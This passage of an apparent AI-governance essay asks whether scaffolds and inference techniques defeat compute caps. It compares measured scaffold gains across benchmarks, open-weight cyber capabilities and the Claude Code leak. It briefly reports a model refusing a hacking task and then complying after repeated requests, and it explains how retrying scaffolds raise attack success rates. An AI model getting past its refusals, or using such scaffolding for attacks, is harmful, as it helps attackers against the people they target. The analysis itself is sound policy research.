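The relevant group of people is also much larger. The estimate of 5,000 is for technical staff at companies that build frontier models. Any programmer with access to a model can write a scaffold, so the number is much closer to the millions or tens of millions at the bottom of the table. Governments could interview 5,000 people about their work but not ten million, and most of those interviews would be a waste of time. Some of this work now also needs little expert labour. In the SelfSearch experiment, an AI agent developed a scaffold for about four dollars.

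The argument about law-abiding people still partly applies here. Most programmers obey the law, and if code-sharing sites removed restricted scaffolds, copying them would no longer be free and easy. A ban could also deprive the field of the papers and shared benchmarks that help people improve on each other's designs. But people can only obey a rule if they can tell when they are breaking it. Nobody trains a model with 10^25 FLOP by accident, but a programmer who improves the loop around a customer-service agent is doing normal commercial work, and may not know that the same loop makes models more capable in general until other people try it.

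The exemption for specific applications does not solve this. A scaffold for writing software has a specific application, but AI research consists largely of writing software. Exempting coding scaffolds would leave some of the most important scaffolds outside the ban, while including them would affect a large part of the software industry. Scher leaves open which research governments should ban, and warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage legitimate research and that governments could use the monitoring for political repression.

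Research bans also become weaker as AI systems do more of the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. One advantage, according to Scher, is that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are also easier to copy and harder to detect.

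A research ban therefore seems much more promising for training recipes than for scaffolds. It could slow the most ambitious scaffold research at large companies, where auditors would already be present, but it would do little about a small group with a downloaded model. How much that limitation matters depends on what such a group can do with a few chips. Barnett points out that if a model is dangerous only when it runs with a great deal of computation, it may need a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring.

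## The case that the model and its computing power set the limits

A scaffold does nothing without a model to call and chips to run it on. If governments controlled the models and most of the chips, perhaps they could let the techniques spread. This would be less intrusive than a research ban because officials would watch data centres rather than programmers.

Heim and Koessler made the first full argument along these lines in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while working at GovAI. They defended compute thresholds as a filter for closer scrutiny, not as a ceiling.

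### Why a new technique may leave the ranking intact

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning adds little to the total, developers repeat it many times for the same model, and the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training. They would allow for enhancements when choosing the threshold. A regulator should decide which finished systems, such as ChatGPT, are worrying and set the threshold to cover the underlying models. It could then lower the threshold by another factor of ten or so to allow for techniques not yet invented.

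Let *D* be the training compute at which models become dangerous with today's techniques. Let *g* be the compute-equivalent gain of future techniques, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. A model trained with *C* operations stays below the danger line if $gC < D$, so the highest safe threshold is

$$T = \frac{D}{g}$$

If *D* is 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold buffer puts the threshold at 10^25. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that past enhancements were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A tenfold buffer would therefore cover many new techniques, but not one at the top of that range, or two fivefold gains that together make a 25-fold gain.

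They did not expect *g* to become very large. They thought enhancements would probably keep improving gradually, but were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, so the models with the most training compute should stay ahead.

This is a good argument for a filter. If a new prompt improves every model equally, the same few models are still the most capable, and the regulator is still looking at the right companies. It is a weaker argument for a cap, which is meant to keep every model below a fixed level of danger. Such a prompt could push many models over that level without changing their ranking. Heim and Koessler accept that enhancements can raise absolute capabilities, and mostly doubt that they change the ranking.

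### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, were a harder test of the argument than anything Heim and Koessler had discussed. In a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

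The effect appeared at more than one company and on more than two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index of general capability has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

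Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but it was rather sudden. Their advice to count only pre-training compute is also out of date, because such a cap would miss reasoning training altogether. A cap that included later training would work better, and might become more effective over time. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

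Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, is harder to count. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Under a strict cap, nobody could legally train a teacher above the limit, but developers could still distil any such model that already existed.

Epoch still sees a use for compute measures. New capabilities will probably still appear first in the models with the most compute, so the measures can help regulators decide which models to examine. Reasoning training also depends on a strong base model. Both points support using compute as a filter more than as a cap.

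### When running costs are a limit

The other half of the view concerns the chips that run a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a GovAI report that develops the earlier essay, uses an estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. On the estimate, those four tenfold increases would be worth 81 (3^4) to 10,000 (10^4) times as much training, so a thousandfold gain is plausible if performance does not plateau first. That gain would be a hundred times larger than Heim and Koessler's buffer.

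If a model needs 100 times more compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who wants to automate a whole research field or attack thousands of companies at once would need a cluster large enough for governments to monitor.

This is much less reassuring when a few good answers would be enough. In Ord's example, someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons could spend heavily on a few questions. Inference can also be spread over many smaller data centres, which makes it harder to monitor than a large training run.

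Ord thinks regulators should keep compute thresholds but adjust them. One option is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers trained them to use a lot of inference. This would cover many reasoning models, but not an ordinary model that an outsider's scaffold runs a thousand times.

Developers can also reduce the compute that inference needs. They can run a model with a lot of compute, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way until it played at a professional level even with its search switched off. Ord was unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, training could build a scaffold's gains into the weights, but that training would at least count towards a cap.

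### Hosted and open-weight models

If the model and its computing power set the limits, how much control is possible depends on who holds the weights. The provider of a hosted model can see what a scaffold is doing and refuse to serve it.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of outside scaffolds with its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, for commercial reasons. Agents can make thousands of requests where a person makes dozens, and the subscriptions did not cover the cost. Programs such as OpenCode had connected outside scaffolds to the subscriptions by imitating Anthropic's own software. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* describes how the company blocked them in January. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that from 5 April subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay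 through the API to use such tools. In May Anthropic restored support with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

The episode shows that a provider can block scaffolds and that their developers will disguise them. Anthropic was trying to control its costs, and always let paying customers use any scaffold. A provider worried about safety would probably do better to look for dangerous requests than to identify particular scaffolds, which programmers can easily rewrite.

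Governments can also restrict access to models. The Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company offer it again to a limited group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI while it runs. Major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. However, Ansari found that this readiness depends on the provider cooperating and on users lacking very advanced skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

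Developers lose nearly all of this control when they release a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, update safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people with the weights can often reverse it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

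Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. AISI found that the best ones trailed closed models by about four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Some capable models need little hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier, at least on benchmarks.

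A compute cap would not preserve this gap between closed and open-weight models. If the best closed models stopped at the cap, open-weight developers could catch up, perhaps within a year, and the most capable legal model might then be one that anyone can download. Unless regulators banned the release of weights above a lower threshold, they would have to base the cap on what people could do with that model, the best available scaffold and a few unmonitored chips. They would then have to assume maximal elicitation, which this view seemed to avoid.

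They would need to get this right the first time. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models rather than rely on controlling their use.

### Whether a cap would slow the invention of techniques

A compute cap might also help indirectly, if researchers needed a lot of compute to invent better techniques. In the best evidence on this, Barnett (2025) found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the pre-training innovations studied. Barnett also added up the operations used to train every model in each original paper. The total for the transformer was about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The largest total, for a method of predicting several tokens at once,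 was almost 10,000 times higher.

A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would likewise have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Caps may rule out more in future, because the compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

The method mostly adds up training runs, so we can learn little from it about scaffolds, which need no training. Scaffolds are most comparable to the nine innovations that used negligible compute. Eight of these were more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, though the tests often needed many chips. The developer of a scaffold also avoids training but has to run the model on enough tasks to see whether the scaffold helps.

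This can add up. Suppose a search tries 60 scaffolds on 100 tasks each, using a million tokens per task and the imaginary model with 100 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, it takes

$$60 \times 100 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A cap on training compute would register none of this. But Barnett also considers a cap on everything an actor computes, with 10^21 FLOP a month as an example, and this search would slightly exceed it. Such a cap could slow scaffold research, although people could get around much of it with shorter tasks or a smaller model. It would also restrict a lot of ordinary AI use.

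Some innovations help less without large amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from older networks to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. This favours the view that compute sets the limits. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that, in experiments on small models, a combination of other improvements had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of up to 3.5 at the scales tested. Both papers study how models are built and trained, so neither can settle how much a scaffold adds to a finished model.

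### What would refute the view

This view would be wrong if someone published an inexpensive technique that let a model below the cap cross a danger threshold. The model would need open weights, since a provider could otherwise intervene, and it would have to run on too few chips for governments to monitor. Regulators would also need to define the threshold in advance, or people could say afterwards that the new capability was not the dangerous one.

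The closest case so far is probably nano-analyzer, a free program from the security company AISLE. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a single file of about 1,700 lines. For every file in a codebase, the program has a cheap model write a security briefing, look for flaws, and then review its findings several times. The model has no control over where to look next.

Fort, who founded AISLE, tested it on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase its restricted Mythos model. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three attempts and correctly reported nothing in three attempts on the repaired code. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw in two of three attempts. AISLE also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel and found several new bugs, some of which the maintainers have confirmed. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

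This result is impressive, but it is not a refutation. The full scan used a small hosted model from OpenAI, while Fort tested the open-weight models only on files with known flaws. The scan left hundreds of candidates, and people had to review the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Fort also did not run the same models without the scaffold, so it is unclear how much the scaffold contributed.

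More importantly, finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and nano-analyzer does not write exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend.

Open-weight models still seemed much weaker at this in the summer of 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best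 American models.

However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But a technique that made that success repeatable would come much closer to refuting the view than nano-analyzer does, and it would not have to get the model to do anything it had not already done once.

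## How much the techniques add to a frozen model

A technique that made Kimi K3's single success repeatable would have to improve the model's performance a lot without changing its weights. Researchers have measured such gains many times, and their results range from zero to 80 percentage points. Differences in the scaffolds they started from explain much of the disagreement.

### Gains measured in training compute

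A gain of ten percentage points may be trivial on one benchmark and take years of work on another, so Davidson and colleagues converted improvements into compute-equivalent gains. This is the *g* that Heim and Koessler's buffer has to cover.

Let $p(C)$ be the score of a model trained with $C$ operations, and $p_T(C)$ the score of the same model with technique $T$. First find the amount of compute $C'$ at which a model without the technique would do equally well:

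$$p(C') = p_T(C)$$

The compute-equivalent gain is then

$$g_T = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 70% when a scaffold lets it search the literature. If a model of the same family would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 70% unaided, the scaffold's gain on those questions is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. A cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would allow the first model and forbid the second, even though the first matches the second's score when it has the scaffold.

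The gain applies only to the task used to measure it. A calculator may give a gain of a factor of 20 in arithmetic and none in translation, whereas extra training usually helps with most tasks. The smaller model in the example has caught up on chemistry questions but probably not on much else.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. They ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion weights, outscored the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the technique was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, they could compare Toolformer only with a model called OPT, which had taken about seven times as much compute. Most of their figures are lower bounds like these,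 and they depend partly on which larger models researchers had tested.

### Why the factors do not multiply

If one technique is worth a factor of 5 and another a factor of 10, it is tempting to conclude that together they are worth 50. This is true only if the second technique is still worth 10 to a model that already has the first. For two techniques *A* and *B*,

$$g_{AB} = g_A \cdot g_{B|A}$$

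where $g_{B|A}$ is the gain from adding *B* to a model that already uses *A*. Papers usually report $g_B$, the gain from adding *B* to a model that uses neither.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, every fivefold increase in training compute adds ten correct answers. A model gets 50 right. A new prompt and a new scaffold each fix ten of its mistakes, so each has a gain of 5, equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. Using both raises the score to 60 if they fix the same ten mistakes, for a combined gain of 5, or to 70 if they fix entirely different ones, for a combined gain of 25.

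Two techniques in the 2023 survey combined differently in science and mathematics. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of about 5 on general science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. When researchers also had the model answer many times and submit its most common answer, the total gain rose to more than 6 in science and more than 2,000 in mathematics. The voting therefore added very little in science and perhaps a factor of 30 in mathematics, though that factor is rough because it is a ratio of two lower bounds.

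Asking a model to work step by step typically helps large models more than small ones, so a factor estimated on a small model may be wrong for a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how much all the techniques would add when combined.

### The 2023 figures

Some of the survey's largest gains came from techniques that change the weights, and are not gains to a frozen model at all.

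| Technique | Are the weights frozen? | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | yes | over 26 on a test of language understanding, less on others |
| Chain of thought | yes | over 9 on many benchmarks |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible solutions | yes | over 10 on short programming tasks |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | no | over 13 on one question-answering benchmark |
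| Toolformer | no | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT: training a model to follow instructions | no | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Developers train today's models to follow instructions, reason at length and call tools, so a 2026 model would think step by step without being told to. The survey also measured gains over a model with no help, a baseline that hardly anybody uses any more.

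Recent studies report gains in percentage points rather than in equivalent training compute. Converting between the two would require a series of models that differ only in training compute, and the leading companies do not release such series. The studies can therefore show whether a technique matters, but not how far below a dangerous level a regulator should set a compute cap.

### How much one working scaffold beats another

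*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most careful recent comparison of scaffolds on several models. Starace tested three scaffolds on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 tasks from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one, with three attempts at each, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

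One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another had the same model play three roles: a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh conversation.

The largest gap was 28 percentage points, on the middle level, where Claude Opus 4.7 got 84% of the tasks right with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. This figure leaves out runs that failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the testing software could not read. Most of those runs used the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace counted them as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two figures, since 14 points is correct if every interrupted run would have failed, and 28 if those runs would have gone like the others.

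The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work. The two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools, helped Opus by nearly the same amount in Starace's statistical model.

Starace had also planned to run the models with their reasoning mode on, but switched it off because the cost was hard to predict. This probably makes the gaps larger than most users would see, because a model that can reason before it acts has less need of a separate planner.

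Other models depended much less on the scaffold. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 4 points on the easy level and 6 on the middle level for GPT-5.5, and 6 and 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even these gaps may be partly noise, since chance differences in scores would produce a gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a less impressive result in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Some readers doubted its results because it uses its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of products like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which companies have worked hard to develop. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

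Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results at random many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat a ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold for GPT-5, in 14.5%. Triframe is more elaborate than Codex because, before every action, it has one copy of the model give advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Codex is closer to a simple loop with long instructions and a good file editor.

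METR gives some reasons the products might do better elsewhere. They are designed for users who check the work as it progresses, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. METR thinks some extra prompting might have helped moderately. A version of GPT-5 OpenAI trained specially for coding might also have done better with Codex, though METR doubts it would have more than doubled the time horizon. Doubling it would still be a considerable gain. Earlier METR tests with three other models had not found major improvements either.

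The third comparison follows a single scaffold over time. Release notes for coding agents regularly list better context management, more tools and cleverer loops. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested whether these changes made one agent better at fixing bugs. They connected 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, to the same open-weight model on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks twice each from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects.

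Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across releases. Some early releases did better than later ones, although the later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, with a correlation of 0.44, but the researchers examined 22 such factors, so a few correlations could have arisen by chance.

This is useful evidence that a frozen model doesn't inevitably get better as programmers keep working on its scaffold, but it has limits. With 50 tasks, each worth two percentage points, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Each attempt also had to finish within ten minutes, which may have penalised the later, more verbose releases. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even the earliest release was a complete coding agent.

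A regulator who assumes maximal elicitation also cares about the best scaffold in the world, and Qwen Code is only one project. If 35 teams had each written a scaffold for the same model, average performance might have stayed flat while the best scaffold improved a lot.

### How bad the starting point was

The studies by METR and by Ben Sghaier and colleagues started from scaffolds that already worked well. Gains can be much larger when the starting point is poor. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. This is one model on one benchmark, but the 29-point difference is far larger than any that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found between releases of Qwen Code.

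The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's earlier reasoning and summarising long histories. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. Without these settings, it had to work out the game again on each turn, and it lost the record of its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

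ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward written notes of its choice. A "provider adapter" instead applies the two settings that OpenAI had used for Sol. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
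| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every level. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

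The table also shows why gains from different techniques do not multiply. Raising reasoning effort above low adds 45 points to the standard score but almost nothing once the adapter is on. Both help the model keep track of a game, and the adapter alone brings the score close to the benchmark's maximum.

The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement about the model. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

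It is debatable whether this counts as a gain from scaffolding. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and to continue from summaries, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. On this view, the standard harness removes something the model is supposed to have. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

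ARC Prize's choice is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter score is the right one for a regulator because it is much closer to what users can get. The 30 or 40 points are a poor forecast of what future scaffolds will add, since OpenAI's customers already had these settings. Restoring a model's memory is a large one-time improvement, and the next scaffold after it may add as little as a new release of Qwen Code.

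A mismatch between training and scaffold may also explain some of the other results. Claude Code and Codex suit the models of the companies that make them, but METR used them for long tasks with no user to interact with. Alibaba designed Qwen Code for its own models, so the early releases may already have suited the one that Ben Sghaier and colleagues used. Starace found that, with faulty runs excluded, the three-role scaffold clearly helped all three Anthropic models on the harder tasks, but not the models from Google and OpenAI. A difference in training could be the cause, though Starace's data cannot establish this.

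### Tools, tokens and the kind of task

Tools can matter more than how the loop is arranged. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that saves the history of each game in a file and lets the model search it and write programs. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with this scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the official listing. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

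The two scores are not quite comparable. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, entries like this one are scored on public games, which a developer can study while building a scaffold. ARC Prize also treats results from a similar scaffold as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

Still, good tools lifted a weaker model above a stronger one, with Opus 5 doing far better than GPT-6 Astra did in the standard harness. Goemans and colleagues worry about this kind of rise in the capability floor. But Opus 5 is a hosted model, so its provider could still intervene.

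It would be risky to expect the same in cyberattacks or biology. The ARC-AGI-3 games follow fixed rules, so the same move always has the same effect. Once a model has written a program that imitates the game correctly, it can use the program to search for the winning moves. A company network has no such rules, and its defenders may respond. In a laboratory experiment, it can take days to find out that a step went wrong.

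Scaffolds may also have less effect on how safely a model behaves than on what it can do. Starace cites a 2026 study in which Gringras ran 62,808 evaluations of six frontier models in four configurations. Scaffolds had only small effects on the safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

The gains from Poetiq's scaffold came largely from more computation, which made each task 38 times more expensive. But the ARC-AGI-3 adapter raised scores while lowering costs, and so did some of the scaffolds in Starace's experiment. On the harder tasks in that experiment, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, the three-role scaffold about 9, and the scaffold with a separate plan about 6. The structured scaffolds also recovered from tool errors more often. Gemini with a separate plan was both the cheapest combination on those tasks, at $0.23 per correct answer, and the most accurate,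 at 86%.

More computation does not always help either. METR worried that its budget of 8 million tokens per task was too small for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but raising it to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The later releases of Qwen Code likewise used many more tokens without fixing more bugs. Inference compute can help a lot when a scaffold uses it for something the model could not otherwise do, such as testing a different solution, but a scaffold can also waste it on rereading files.

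The ranking of models may be more stable than their scores. In another 2026 study that Starace cites, Ndzomga examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. This supports Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter, but not the case for a cap.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

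There is good reason to expect prompts and scaffolds to add less to newer models. Developers notice which ones work and train the next model to do the same things without them. A model that already plans and checks its answers should gain less from a scaffold that tells it to. If so, the elicitation gap would shrink on its own as models improved, and a regulator would need to worry less about techniques that appear after a licence is granted.

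Starace made this prediction in advance, and it held only on the easy tasks. With the faulty runs left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold there was 25 points for Anthropic's small model Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for the large Opus. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the most capable of the three, gained the most. (With the faulty runs counted as failures, the gaps did not follow the size of the model on either level.)

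Gains do not always grow with capability. GPT-5.5 was among the most capable models in the experiment but had small gaps on both levels, and the weaker model gained more in *AI4AI at Test-Time*.

The results from ARC-AGI-3 show how much depends on the measure. The table gives the best score in each setup for three successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning | Points gained | Ratio of scores | Share of missing points recovered |
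|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 2.9 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | 1.6 | over 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 1.4 | 100% |

Whether the gain is shrinking depends on how it is measured. As a ratio, it shrank. In points, it rose and then fell. As a share of the points that the model had been missing, it went from less than a third to all of them. The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and GPT-6 Astra played a set that ARC Prize holds back. Better data would not settle the question, because a model that scores 70% unaided cannot gain more than 30 points, however good the scaffold is.

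A simple model explains much of this. Suppose a scaffold lets a model try a task *k* times and can recognise a success, and suppose the attempts are independent. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the scaffold adds

$$\Delta(p) = 1 - (1-p)^k - p$$

to its success rate. With ten attempts, a model that almost never succeeds (*p* = 0.001) gains less than one percentage point. A model that succeeds one time in ten gains 55 points, and one that already succeeds nine times in ten gains only 10. The scaffold helps most with tasks that the model can do occasionally.

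Most scaffolds do more than retry, but the measured results follow a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 already got 83% of the easy GAIA tasks right with ReAct, so it had little room to improve there but plenty on the harder tasks. Haiku, the weaker model, got only 23% of the easy tasks right when it had to follow a plan it had written in advance, which was worse than with the other scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough.

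If this is right, the gains from scaffolds shrink on any particular benchmark as models improve. But better models also begin to succeed occasionally at harder tasks, where scaffolds then start to help, so the overall gain need not shrink. Nobody has yet tested this properly, which would take a series of models, several good scaffolds with equal tools, and tasks ranging from easy to nearly impossible.

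The tasks that worry regulators are often ones the best AI models can do only occasionally, and the simple model predicts the largest gains on such tasks. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, with a scaffold that only restarts the task. Repeated attempts against one real company would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders, but an attacker could try ten different companies.

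## How fast techniques spread and whether secrecy delays them

If a scaffold can make a model's rare successes common, it matters how long its builders can keep it secret. AI companies have often tried to keep their methods secret, mostly for commercial reasons. Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding agent and tried to get the copies removed. OpenAI sold a reasoning model without explaining how it had trained it, and competitors worked out the method. Both episodes have precise dates, so we can estimate how long secrecy delayed the spread of these techniques.

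### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer and calls a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Customers normally get the program in a form that a computer can run but people can hardly read. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic shipped an update that contained an internal debugging file. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage with the full source code (nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, spotted the leak, and within hours people had put copies of the code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Anthropic said the cause was human error in packaging the release, not a security breach.

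Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the leak exposed Claude Code's scaffold but not the Claude model's weights. Readers of the code could see how Claude Code chooses the text it gives the model, which tools it offers and how its loop works. They could also see a feature called "dreaming", which has the model periodically review its tasks and consolidate its memories, and an unreleased mode in which the agent keeps working while the user is idle. To run the code, someone still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or adapt the code to call a different model.

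Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that gets websites to take material down before a court reviews the claim. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders). Many of these were legitimate copies of a project Anthropic had itself made public, according to Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose copy contained no leaked code, only a small edit of his own (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The figure is therefore not a count of leaked copies, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats it as one.

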